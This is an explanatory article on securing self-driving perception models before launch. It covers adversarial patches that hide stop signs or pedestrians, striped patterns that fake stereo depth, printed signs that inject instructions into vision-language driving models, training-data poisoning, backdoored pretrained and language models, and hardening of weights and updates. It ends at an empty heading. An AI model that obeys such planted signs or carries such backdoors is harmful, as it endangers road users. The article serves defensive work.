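# Defence in depth for a self-driving vehicle's perception model before launch: hardening, adversarial training, privacy and their trade-offs

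## What a perception model does and what a safety team must protect

A self-driving vehicle's perception model is the neural network, or group of networks, that turns data from the vehicle's sensors into a list of the vehicles, pedestrians, lanes and signs around it, with their positions and distances. The rest of the driving software works from that list, so the vehicle may not brake for a pedestrian who is missing from it.

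An attacker can stick a printed pattern on a stop sign so that a perception model misses it, slip doctored images into the training data, copy the finished model, or probe it to find out whose street recordings it was trained on. Engineers have defences against each of these attacks, but most of the defences reduce accuracy on ordinary roads, use more computing time in the vehicle, or remove detail from the training data, so a safety team has to choose among them before launch. The usual principle for combining them is defence in depth, which means using several defences so that an attack must defeat all of them to do harm.

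### From sensor to brake

Three kinds of sensor usually feed the model. Cameras record colour, so they can pick out signs and traffic lights, but they measure distance poorly and work less well in darkness, rain and fog. Lidar sends out laser pulses and builds a cloud of 3D points from the reflections, giving precise distances but no colour. Radar uses radio waves, which produce a coarse picture but work well in bad weather and measure how fast an object is approaching.

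Distance affects the three sensors differently. *CLOCs-R* (Beuck, Nguyen and Dhakal, 2026), a proposal for combining them, describes one daytime frame in which a car 14 m away returned about 2,000 lidar points and a car 63 m away returned 39. Radar returns in the same frame reached 171 m.

The software aligns these streams in time and space, and the perception model outputs boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. A filter discards boxes below a threshold and removes duplicates. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a defence for camera-based detectors, sets the threshold at 0.3, a common choice. At that setting, an attacker can hide a stop sign by lowering its score to 0.29, without removing all trace of it from the network's calculations.

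Next, a tracker links boxes from one frame to the next and estimates each object's speed and heading. The planner picks a path and a speed, and the controller issues the steering, acceleration and braking commands. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception in *SoK* and point out that each module relies on the output of the one before it, so an error in perception can affect braking.

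Perception has to be fast. The cameras behind nuScenes, a public driving dataset, deliver a frame every 83 milliseconds, and *FastBEVFusion* (Sanitz, Gülsoylu and colleagues, 2026) uses that interval as the limit for real-time detection. At 120 km/h a vehicle travels about 11 m in a third of a second, in addition to the 72 m the paper gives for an emergency stop. Many of the most accurate models that combine camera and lidar take 100 to 500 milliseconds per frame, and a defence that adds computation uses some of the same time. Wu and colleagues ran a small detector on an embedded computer at 66.9 frames per second, but when they ran ten varied copies of it together as a defence, the rate fell to 5.4. At that rate each frame takes roughly 185 milliseconds, in which a vehicle at motorway speed travels about 6 m.

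### Early and late fusion

Fusion combines data from several sensors, and the stage at which it happens affects security. Early fusion merges raw or lightly processed data before the network extracts features, for instance by projecting each lidar point into the camera image. Late fusion runs a separate detector on each sensor's data and then reconciles the lists of boxes. Many recent models instead merge the features computed from each sensor's data, often on a shared map of the road viewed from above.

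Whether a second sensor gives a second chance to catch an object depends on how the system combines the sensors. In two designs that Beuck and colleagues review, an attacker who hides an object from the lidar also hides it from the vehicle. The late-fusion method, CLOCs, raised the detection score for cars by 5.9 points on KITTI, another public driving dataset. But CLOCs only rescores candidates from the lidar detector, so it can't recover an object that the detector never proposed, even if the camera shows it clearly. The early-fusion method, PointPainting, attaches labels from the camera image to lidar points, so it can't help with an object that has no lidar points.

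Khan and colleagues identify two more weaknesses. An attacker can exploit late fusion by deceiving each sensor separately, and can also target the rule for settling disagreements between sensors.

### Counting hits, misses and false detections

Suppose a test set contains five pedestrians and the detector outputs six boxes. A box is a hit if it overlaps a real pedestrian closely enough; usually the area the two boxes share must be more than half of the total area they cover. Precision is the share of boxes that are hits, and recall is the share of real pedestrians that the detector hits. Sort the boxes by confidence and count down the list:

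| Confidence | Result | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | hit | 1.00 | 0.2 |
| 0.90 | hit | 1.00 | 0.4 |
| 0.80 | false detection | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| 0.70 | hit | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| 0.60 | false detection | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| 0.40 | hit | 0.67 | 0.8 |

The fifth pedestrian gets no box, which is a miss. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) defines average precision (AP) as the area under the curve of precision against recall. Each hit here adds a strip 0.2 wide and as tall as the precision at that row, so AP is 0.2 × (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.67) = 0.68. Most papers on driving write that as 68 out of 100. The mean AP across all object classes (cars, pedestrians, cyclists and so on) is mAP.

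That 68 is the detector's clean accuracy, its performance on inputs that nobody has tampered with. If two of the pedestrians wear a printed pattern and the boxes at 0.95 and 0.70 disappear, the remaining detections are a hit, two false detections and a hit, and AP falls to 0.2 × (1.00 + 0.50) = 0.30, or 30%. This is the detector's robust accuracy, its performance on inputs altered by a stated attack of stated strength. The number is nearly meaningless unless the attack is stated, because a larger or better pattern would produce a different score.

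The made-up figures are fairly close to real ones. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 detectors against patches that hide pedestrians. Without any defence, the detectors' AP averaged 30.7 and ranged from 4.6 to 65.1. The best defence raised the average to 76.5. The defence that located the patches best was not the one that best restored pedestrian detection, which is a good reason to score defences on pedestrian detection and not on how precisely they outline the patch.

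Some papers instead report attack success rate, the percentage of frames in which the attack works. Wu and colleagues count an attack as successful if the detector misses the object, mislabels it or puts the box in the wrong place, and they also report clean mAP. Both measures matter because lowering the confidence threshold brings back a stop sign that an attacker has half hidden, but also lets through more false detections on ordinary roads. A vehicle that brakes for things that aren't there is dangerous too.

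### Four kinds of attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides a standard vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. It separates attacks during training from attacks on a finished model, and sorts them by the property they violate. Four kinds of attack matter most for a vehicle.

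**Deceiving the running model** threatens safety. The attacker makes an adversarial example, an input altered to make the model get it wrong. If the alteration is made in the world (a sticker, a pattern, a projected light) and not in the image file, it is a physical attack. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and the classifier labelled it 80 km/h. NIST calls this kind of attack evasion and classifies it under integrity, but safety is the more useful word for a car because the consequence is physical.

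**Poisoning the training** threatens the model's integrity. An attacker who controls some of the training images, their labels or the training code can make the model worse in general or plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. For example, a backdoored detector could fail only when a particular yellow square appears on a sign. Ordinary accuracy tests won't find the backdoor because the test images don't contain the square. To use a backdoor, the attacker needs access to the training data or code beforehand and to the road afterwards.

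**Stealing the weights** threatens confidentiality. The weights are the numbers that a network learns in training. A thief can copy them from a server or an onboard computer, or approximate the model by sending it many inputs and recording the outputs. The loss is partly commercial, but theft also makes the model easier to deceive. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) reports that attackers usually build a patch against one detector, and that such patches work poorly on others. The paper also sets out a way to optimise one patch against several detectors at once to make it carry over to unseen ones, so secrecy gives only partial protection.

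**Extracting facts about the training data** threatens privacy. In membership inference, the attacker uses a model's behaviour to work out whether a given record was in its training set. Other attacks reconstruct parts of the data. Vassilev and colleagues warn that encrypting the data during training doesn't prevent this, since the leak comes from the finished model. They also use "privacy" for theft of the model, but that needs different defences and harms the company rather than the passers-by in street footage.

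A fifth property is availability, which an attacker can violate by slowing the model down. With 83 milliseconds between frames, a slow model soon becomes a safety problem.

### Threat models and adaptive attacks

No defence works against every attacker, so a threat model states which one a defence is meant to stop: who they are, what they know, what they can tamper with and what they want. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a defence can't be properly tested without a threat model, because nobody can say what would count as a failure.

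Wu and colleagues give a fairly complete example. Their attacker wants the detector to miss, mislabel or misplace an object that is really there; inventing objects is out of scope. The attacker can put a pattern on or near the object, or project one onto it, but can't alter the camera's image file. In the harder of their two settings, the attacker also knows everything about the defence except the random numbers it draws as it runs.

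That last assumption follows Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography that defenders should assume the enemy knows how the system works. Carlini and colleagues allow a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. Fresh random numbers meet both conditions, but the design of a defence installed in thousands of vehicles doesn't.

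An adaptive attack is designed by someone who knows which defences are in place. If a filter removes patches with sharp, busy textures, for example, the attacker prints a smooth one. Carlini and colleagues consider tests against attackers who don't adapt to be of very limited use, and report that other researchers have quickly found flaws in most proposed defences. In a benchmark six years later, Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks got past many patch defences, though defences with complex or randomised models held up better. A robust accuracy figure from a fixed set of old patches is best read as an upper limit on accuracy under adaptive attack.

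Ordinary testing can't replace testing against an attacker, who searches for failures instead of sampling at random. If a system fails on one in a billion random trials, a million such trials have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of showing a failure.

It is unclear how likely such an attacker is. Carlini and colleagues note in a footnote that real adversaries may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars. A team can reasonably lower its risk estimate for that reason, provided it writes the assumption into the threat model, where others can challenge it.

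### Defence in depth

"Defence in depth" was originally a military phrase. According to *Defense in Depth*, a short history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the French and German armies of the First World War used it for deep systems of connected trenches meant to stop an enemy who broke through the front line. Engineers at the Hanford plutonium reactors borrowed the idea in the 1940s as "lines of defense", and by 1965 the US Atomic Energy Commission was applying the present term to civilian reactors.

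The fullest statement of defence in depth is the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996). It sets out five levels, from preventing faults to emergency response outside the plant, and each level comes into play if the one before it fails. The levels must be independent, so that a failure at one does not cause the next to fail. The report singles out fire, flooding and earthquakes because each can disable several levels together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Two checks in a vehicle that use the same camera image are open to this kind of failure, since a single sticker may defeat both.

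For a perception model the layers sit at different stages of its life, and the stage where the team applies a defence is often not the stage where the attacker strikes:

| Stage | Defence | Attack it counters | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Anonymisation: removing faces, number plates and other identifying details | Extracting facts about people in the recordings | Privacy |
| Data collection and training | Hardening of data and training code against tampering | Poisoning and backdoors | Integrity |
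| Training | Adversarial training: training on adversarial examples so that the model learns to withstand them | Deceiving the running model | Safety |
| Training | Differential privacy: a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the model | Extracting facts about the training data | Privacy |
| Stored model | Hardening of the weights against copying and alteration | Theft and tampering | Confidentiality, integrity |
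| Running vehicle | Hardening of the onboard computer and its software | Theft and tampering | Confidentiality, integrity |
| Running vehicle | Input checks, comparison between sensors, and a fallback such as slowing or stopping | Deceiving the running model | Safety |

Few of these defences back each other up. Only two of the seven, adversarial training and the checks in the running vehicle, help prevent a sticker from causing a crash, so a team could adopt the other five and still have no defence against deception.

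### Why the choice comes before launch

Three of the defences change the weights: adversarial training, differential privacy, and anonymisation, if the team retrains on the altered images. A retrained network can make mistakes that the old one didn't, so the team has to test it again. *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (Dede, Naydenov and colleagues, 2021), a report for the European Union, makes the general point that models change behaviour when manufacturers update them, so security and robustness checks must recur throughout a model's life. If the team discovers after validation that the model needs adversarial training, it will have to repeat much of that validation.

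Launch also changes what an attacker can reach. Before launch, the weights are on the company's own machines and in a few test cars. Afterwards, anyone can buy or hire a vehicle, try patterns in front of it for as long as they like, or remove its computer to try to copy the weights. The company can send new weights to the fleet, but it can't recall a stolen copy or any information it reveals about people in the training data.

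Checks in the running vehicle are easier to add later because they don't have to change the model's weights. But each check takes some of the time between frames, so a team that launches with a model already close to the 83-millisecond limit has little room for them.

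## When a deceived model becomes a dangerous vehicle

At 35 mph (56 km/h) a vehicle covers about 1.3 m in the 83 milliseconds between camera frames. If its perception model misses a stop sign in one frame and finds it in the next, the miss doesn't affect the drive, but if the model misses the sign in every frame until the vehicle is too close to stop, the vehicle drives through the junction without stopping. An attack success rate averaged over frames doesn't distinguish these cases, because it counts missed frames but ignores when they happen.

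The model-level effect of an attack is a wrong output, usually counted frame by frame. The vehicle-level effect is a wrong action, such as crossing a stop line, leaving the lane or braking for no reason. Observing the vehicle-level effect usually requires a closed-loop test, in which the vehicle's decisions change what its sensors record next. An open-loop test plays back fixed recordings, so a vehicle that brakes late in frame 10 still gets the same frame 11.

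Khan and colleagues found that most of the 48 attack studies they reviewed used datasets or simulators, and only a subset included physical tests. They attribute this to cost, safety rules and access to equipment. These reasons are fair, but they mean that the evidence of danger on real roads depends mostly on a handful of studies.

### What stands between a missed frame and a missed sign

An attacker first has to get past the tracker, which starts a track after a set number of consecutive detections and deletes it after a set number of consecutive misses. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) compares several settings. Autoware, an open-source driving program, starts a track after 3 detections and drops it after 5 misses. A tracker from the research literature needs 4 detections and tolerates up to 40 misses. At 20 frames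 a second, 40 misses last two seconds, during which a vehicle at 35 mph travels 31 m.

Braking distance determines which missed detections matter. A vehicle at speed v that brakes with deceleration a needs v²/2a to stop. With hard braking at 6 m/s², that is about 10 m at 25 mph, 15 m at 30 mph and 20 m at 35 mph. An attack that hides a sign has to work between the braking distance and the maximum range at which the detector would otherwise see the sign, because inside the braking distance the vehicle has either started to brake already or can't stop in time anyway.

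Other sensors and maps can provide information that the camera misses. Lidar may detect a pedestrian the camera doesn't, but it can't read signs, and some attacks deceive both sensors. A map that marks stop lines lets the planner stop at a junction whose sign has vanished, but it won't include a sign that a road crew put up this morning. Finally, planner rules and the controller can reject a command that makes no sense for the route.

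*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, a 2018 paper, argues that much of this protection is needed even without attackers. Stop signs blow over, some junctions lack the sign they should have, and pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them. A vehicle that depends on reading every sign is already unsafe, and making its detector resist tiny alterations is not clearly an improvement if the detector then reads ordinary signs less well. This is a good argument against hardening only the sign reader, but it is less reassuring about attacks. Signs fall over at scattered places, while an attacker can choose a blind junction with fast cross-traffic, where every vehicle running the same model may fail.

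### Stop signs in a simulated drive

Researchers were slow to check whether deceiving a perception model makes the vehicle dangerous. In 2022, Shen, Wang and colleagues reported in *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* that no published study of a stop-sign attack had tested the whole driving system.

Wang, Luo and colleagues ran such a test the following year. They printed full-size stop signs carrying patches from earlier papers, filmed them by the roadside from 45 m down to 4 m, and measured how often each detector missed the sign in each 5 m stretch. They then simulated a vehicle driving towards a stop sign and randomly deleted detections at the measured rates. The simulated vehicle used a standard tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software and a conventional speed controller.

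The most successful patch hid the sign in 71.2% of frames on average. No attack made the vehicle cross the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 mph in any condition where the vehicle stopped reliably for a clean sign.

The 71.2% figure is misleading because it averages nine distance bands, and in the five bands beyond 20 m the detector, an old model called YOLO v2, missed the unaltered sign too. Those five bands were still counted as complete successes for the attack. Between 10 and 15 m, the detector found the patched sign slightly more often than the clean one.

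With another patch, the newer YOLO v3 still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 m, just before the braking point at 30 mph. If misses are independent, the chance of five in a row is about 1 in 120,000, so even Autoware, which drops tracks quickly, would keep tracking the sign.

The team then redesigned the attacks to account for the vehicle. They trained each patch only for the range of distances that matters, and showed it at each apparent size about as often as an approaching camera would see it. Each row below covers ten simulated runs.

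| Detector and speed | Frames missed, older attack | Stop lines crossed, older attack | Frames missed, redesigned attack | Stop lines crossed, redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, 25 mph | 71.2% | 0% | 87.8% | 100% |
| YOLO v3, 25 mph | 53.3% | 0% | 70.4% | 40% |
| YOLO v3, 30 mph | 53.3% | 0% | 70.4% | 100% |
| YOLO v5, 25 mph | 41.0% | 0% | 62.3% | 0% |
| YOLO v5, 30 mph | 41.0% | 0% | 62.3% | 80% |
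| YOLO v5, 35 mph | 41.0% | 0% | 62.3% | 100% |

The patch that hid the sign in 62.3% of frames was far more dangerous at 35 mph than the one that hid it in 71.2% of frames at 25 mph. With the same patch and the same detector, a 10 mph increase in speed turned a harmless attack into certain failure, because a faster vehicle must decide while the sign is still small and far away.

Vehicle settings strongly affected how often the older attacks succeeded. The older YOLO v5 patch was designed without considering braking. At 35 mph with Autoware's tracker, it caused a violation in half the runs when the vehicle braked gently at 3.4 m/s², which takes 36 m, and in none when the vehicle could brake at 6 m/s². The redesigned patch succeeded in 90 to 100% of runs under either setting.

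Pedestrian detection was more vulnerable to attack than sign detection. A printed T-shirt pattern from earlier work led to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs on average, and a redesigned version raised this to 82%. So the finding that older attacks had no effect holds only for stop signs.

The results may overstate the danger because the attacker knew the detector's weights. They may also understate it because the simulator drew each miss independently. Consecutive frames on a real road look alike, so misses probably bunch together, and bunched misses would delete a track more easily than the simulation allows.

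### Production cars in a car park

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three sign-hiding attacks on four production cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. The cars were not driverless, but had driver-assistance systems that show recognised signs on the dashboard. The team used open models to design the patches, since the cars' own software is secret, and drove past the signs at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure.

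Of 30 combinations of car, sign type, attack and open model, 28 failed in all three attempts. The other two succeeded in all three, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition. The success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar models.

The researchers suspected that the cars' memory explained part of the gap. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute, and then drove on. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. Such a car forgets a sign only after passing it, so an attack that hides a sign has to work at every moment when the car could register it, whereas an attack that plants a fake sign has to work only once.

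If an attack succeeds with probability f on each of the vehicle's m separate chances to register a sign, hiding a sign succeeds overall with probability fᵐ, because it must work every time. Faking a sign needs to work only once, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ. With f at 50% and five chances, hiding works 3% of the time and faking 97%. In one pair of published attacks by the same research group, the hiding patch succeeded in 87.1% of frames and the fake sign in roughly a third as many. When the calculation included the system's memory of detected signs, hiding fell to 45.1% and faking rose to 87.6%, so the frame-by-frame rates had ranked the two attacks in the wrong order.

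Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the one car without it also resisted every attack, and the car that two patches fooled had it.

The low test speed also makes the cars look more resistant than they would at road speed. The number of chances to register a sign, m, is the viewing distance divided by the distance the car travels while registering it. If registering takes a second, the longest the researchers found, a car approaching from 50 m gets about 22 chances at 5 mph and about 3 at 35 mph. A patch that works 90% of the time at each chance would hide the sign on 9% of approaches at 5 mph and 71% at 35 mph. The 5 mph limit was a sensible safety precaution, but the result is weak evidence of resistance at road speed. None of the patches was tailored to the cars either.

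By contrast, the older *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one commercial car's recognition system in real driving conditions. Together, the two studies suggest that laboratory attacks work on some production systems, but not predictably, so a team has to test its own system rather than assume it is resistant.

### Whole driving agents in CARLA

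A driving agent is a complete program that takes sensor data and issues steering, throttle and brake commands. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three published agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails, in the CARLA driving simulator without changing the agents' code. All three drive from camera images without lidar. The attacker knew the neural network's weights but nothing about the surrounding software, and placed patches at two locations in one virtual town.

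Patches designed to stop the vehicle worked on all three agents. Colour and lighting had to be right; a patch optimised without allowing for the simulator's lighting had no effect.

Patches designed to steer the vehicle out of its lane or make it miss a turn failed at first on TCP and NEAT, even though they fooled the neural network. On a straight road, TCP's network chose a path left into the oncoming lane, but the vehicle carried on straight because TCP has a rule that compares the network's path with the next GPS waypoint and uses the waypoint's direction if the two differ too much. When the researchers switched that rule off, the patch succeeded. Switching off NEAT's rules wasn't enough, probably because its PID controller, a standard feedback loop that turns a planned path into smooth steering, damped the error.

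On TCP, the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks impossible at at least 30% of locations in the town. It is a useful defence that takes almost no computing time, but it doesn't rule out attacks at the other locations, and it relies on GPS data that this attacker couldn't tamper with.

None of the agents had a rule that overruled the false stop. It makes sense to treat braking differently from steering. The vehicle's route makes a wild steering command easy to spot, but it doesn't show whether the road ahead is clear. Any rule that lets the vehicle ignore a braking command will eventually make it ignore a real pedestrian.

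### False distances from striped patterns

Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, exploit this weakness through stereo cameras, which measure distance with two lenses side by side. The software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it shifts between them. Distance is inversely proportional to the shift, so a small matching error can greatly change the estimated distance to a faraway object. On a repeating pattern, several matches look equally good, and the software may pick the wrong one.

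The researchers tested two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks, a model that combines stereo with lidar, and two commercial cameras. On one of the cameras, the ZED2, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 m farther away or 12 m closer than it was. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car at a controlled test site. Half a second of projection was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. The team demonstrated the attack at speeds up to 40 km/h only in CARLA, a driving simulator.

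At 20 frames a second, an attack that works for half a second affects ten frames. Over a ten-second approach, that is a success rate of 5% by frame count, but the trackers described above need only three or four detections in a row to accept an object. The hazard here is a sudden stop with traffic behind. Making an obstacle look 20 m farther away could be worse, since the vehicle would start braking late.

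Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, points out that the same errors can arise naturally, without an attacker, and the university gives the stripes of a fence as an example. A defence against this attack would therefore also help on ordinary roads.

### Printed instructions and vision-language models

Some newer driving systems put a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text, between the cameras and the controls. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) showed in *CHAI* that such a model may follow instructions on a sign held up in front of it. Their method searches for wording, colours and placement that work across many images of a scene, using the model's outputs without access to its weights.

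The driving test used DriveLM, a research system in which a model answers a series of questions about six camera images and then says what the vehicle should do. With OpenAI's GPT-4o answering, the signs produced the attacker's chosen action in 81.8% of cases, and in 81.9% on images not used in the optimisation. With InternVL, a smaller open model, the rate on unseen images was 51.3%, but InternVL gave the attacker's answer 33.1% of the time with no sign present, which reflects the model's poor driving more than the attack.

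All of these are changed answers to questions about still images. The headline of The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* overstates the experiment, in which no self-driving car moved. The physical part used a small robot vehicle with a second robot parked in front of it. Printed signs led GPT-4o to order the robot forward in 87.8% of cases when the sign was on the obstacle and 92.5% when it stood to one side, compared with 4.3% without a sign. The researchers measured these rates on photographs of the scene in varying light and positions. In one case, the model's explanation mentioned that the vehicle could collide with something but still recommended proceeding because the sign suggested it was safe.

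The study's only closed-loop test involved a simulated drone choosing between two roofs. A sign reading "Safe to land" diverted it to the dangerous roof in 92% of flights, compared with 72.8% of cases in the still-image version of the task. The scenes differed, so the comparison is rough, but the attack succeeded more often in flight, the opposite of the stop-sign results. With a fixed stop sign, the tracker and the braking distance absorbed most of the errors, whereas the drone's errors led it directly to the wrong roof.

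### What to score a defence on

A defence should be scored mainly on how the vehicle behaves in closed loop, with and without the attack, at the speeds the fleet will drive. For a hidden stop sign, Shen and colleagues measure the percentage of runs in which the vehicle crosses the stop line and how far past it the vehicle goes. For pedestrians, the obvious measure is collisions. Unwanted braking should be scored separately, both under attack and over many kilometres of ordinary road.

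Combined scores can mislead. *AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on driving systems, uses CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.8 for running a stop sign. A vehicle that finishes its route after hitting one pedestrian scores 50, the same as one that an adversarial patch brings to a harmless halt halfway. A safety team needs these outcomes reported separately.

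Open-loop scores are a poor substitute for closed-loop tests, even when they include a planner. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares open-loop and closed-loop results for two planners trained on extra dangerous scenes. One set of scenes gave the planner DiffusionDrive its best open-loop collision rate, but its closed-loop collision rate was 38.8%, no better than the 37.5% it had without the extra training.

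*KG-ASG* (2026), a study of staged traffic conflicts, observes that closed-loop testing usually lowers attack success because the vehicle can brake or steer away. But small early errors can accumulate into a later failure. *ReasonBreak* (2026) notes that averaging over a whole run then understates the attack, while judging by a single moment overstates it. It therefore subtracts the drift that occurs in runs without an attack and counts a success only when the excess stays above a threshold for several consecutive steps.

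The same reasoning shows how a frame-level score can give a misleading picture of a defence. Suppose a filter makes a hidden stop sign detectable again in a random half of the frames. Counted by frame, the attack still succeeds 50% of the time at any speed. A tracker that needs four detections in a row would take 30 frames on average to start a track, or 1.5 seconds at 20 frames a second. Once the track starts, a run of 40 misses is practically impossible. Including braking distance, the vehicle needs to start detecting the sign about 27 m away at 25 mph and about 44 m away at 35 mph. If the detector's range is 35 m, the filter is good enough on a 25 mph residential street but usually too late on a 35 mph road.

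Frame-level results are still worth collecting, provided the team breaks them down by distance and compares them with results for a clean sign. They take little effort to gather, and they show how close a system is to failing, which a count of violations alone can hide. In the stop-sign simulations, YOLO v5 at 35 mph went from no violations to violations in every run when the average miss rate rose from 41.0% to 62.3%.

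## Hardening: protecting the data, the weights and the onboard computer

Hardening means protecting a model's data, weights, software and hardware from tampering and theft, without changing the task the model learns. If it works, the network running in the vehicle is bit-for-bit identical to the one the team tested and approved. Robustness, which is how well that network performs on altered inputs, is a separate property. Even perfect hardening doesn't change the model's output for any camera image, so a sticker that hid a stop sign from the model before hardening will still hide it afterwards.

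For the same reason, hardening reduces accuracy very little. Its drawbacks are slower start-up, more engineering work and a vehicle that is harder to repair.

### Training data and outside labels

Provenance is a record of where each piece of data came from and who has changed it. A recording vehicle can compute a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single bit. If the team checks the hashes before every training run, someone who breaks into the storage server can't swap images unnoticed. Hashing takes negligible computing time, but the bookkeeping is tedious. Hashes don't help if the scene was doctored before the vehicle recorded it, or if an outside labelling firm draws the wrong boxes.

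The practical way to check labels is to relabel a random sample. If a share q of the images is doctored and reviewers recheck n of them, the sample includes at least one doctored image with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. In *VillainNet*, an attack on traffic-sign classifiers, Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues (2025) doctored 10% of the training images. At that rate, a sample of 50 includes a doctored image 99.5% of the time. At 0.1%, reviewers need about 3,000 images for a 95% chance, or roughly 50 hours of work at a minute each, which is reasonable for a safety-critical model.

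The reviewers also have to recognise doctored images. *CIS-BA* (2025), a study of backdoors in object detectors, describes an earlier attack that makes detectors miss objects without altering any labels, so a label check would not catch it.

Poisoning can also target a single input. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, point out that researchers evaluate such attacks by their average success rate over randomly selected targets. An attacker who needs only one sign at one junction to be misread will pick an easy one, so a low average isn't very reassuring.

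### Pretrained components

Teams often start from a network someone else has trained. Oygenblik and colleagues note that training a certain adaptable type of network often takes more than a thousand GPU-hours, which is why organisations share trained copies. Dede and colleagues count such third-party models as part of the supply chain and want security policies to cover the firms that provide them.

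A published hash proves that a download matches what the publisher released, but not that the publisher is honest. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a study of language models, therefore lists signatures and evidence of a model's lineage alongside hashes. It reports planting a backdoor in Phi-2, a small language model, in 332 seconds, and contrasts this with the 2024 backdoor in the xz-utils software library, which took about two years of social engineering. The comparison slightly exaggerates how much faster the model attack is, because the 332 seconds don't include persuading anyone to use the backdoored model.

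A network's structure needs checking as well as its weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes networks with a hidden branch that stays dormant until a certain pattern appears and then overrides the normal output. In one experiment, researchers reset all the weights and retrained the network on clean images. The hidden branch still worked 96.2% of the time, while an ordinary backdoor stored in the weights worked less than 2% of the time.

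A simple precaution is to write the network's structure in-house and load only the weights from the supplier, in a file format that can't run code. This prevents hidden branches in the structure, but the weights may still contain a backdoor.

### From the build server to the vehicle

After training, a build server packages the weights with the driving software, and the team signs the package with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that nobody has altered the package since. Signing takes almost no computing time; the hard part is guarding the private key. The signature does not detect tampering that happened before signing. With ordinary software, the team can check for this by building the same source code on two independent machines and comparing the results. Training runs seldom match bit for bit, so this comparison can cover the packaging but usually not the training.

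**Encrypted weights** stop a thief who removes the storage chip from reading the model. A modern processor can decrypt a 200 MB model in a fraction of a second. Once decrypted for use, though, the weights sit in memory in readable form unless the hardware encrypts memory too. Managing the keys is the larger burden, because if every vehicle has its own, a garage that replaces the computer needs a new key from the manufacturer. Encryption also doesn't stop attackers from copying the model through its outputs or learning secrets through side channels such as power consumption, two attacks that Gupta and Passerone list.

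**Secure boot** is a chain of signature checks. A small program that the chip maker fixes permanently into the processor checks the boot loader, which checks the operating system, which checks the perception software and its weights. Trusted hardware, a protected part of the chip, holds the keys and never releases them, even to someone who controls the operating system. Checking 200 MB adds perhaps a few tenths of a second at start-up. A worn-out storage cell can cause the same check failure as an attack, so the team needs to keep a second signed copy in the vehicle to prevent a hardware fault from stranding it.

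Secure boot checks the weights only as they load. Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by rapidly accessing neighbouring rows, can change them afterwards. *BridgeHammer* (2026) cites earlier work in which a single flipped bit installed a backdoor in some models, and examines chips whose processor and graphics unit share memory, so that the graphics unit reads the weights from where the processor loaded them. *ROBBIN* (2026) questions the published attacks because they assume that an attacker can flip any chosen bit. Real memory chips also flip unwanted bits nearby, so the reported results typically reflect one favourable outcome on one device.

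To flip bits in the model's weights, an attacker first needs to run code on the vehicle's computer. Error-correcting memory repairs many of these flips. Software can also detect changes by hashing the weights again every minute or so, which uses a little processor time and can leave a change undetected for about a minute.

**Authenticated over-the-air updates** extend the signature check to new software. The vehicle should also reject any version older than the one it has, or an attacker could send it an old signed package with a known flaw. The vehicle needs storage for two versions in case the new one fails, and every new set of weights needs testing. The serious remaining danger is a stolen signing key, which would let the thief send weights to every vehicle and create a common-cause failure across the fleet. Releasing each update to a few vehicles first limits the damage.

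**Limits on debug access and outputs** remove the remaining easy routes for an attacker. Circuit boards have ports through which engineers read memory, and an open port exposes the decrypted weights, so encryption no longer protects them. Locking the ports takes little work but makes failed units harder to investigate. Confidence scores should also stay out of unprotected logs. If a test patch lowers a sign's score from 0.8 to 0.6, an attacker who sees the scores learns that the patch is improving. Hiding the scores slows the search for an effective patch, but the attacker can still judge each attempt by watching the dashboard and the brakes.

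### Screening for backdoors

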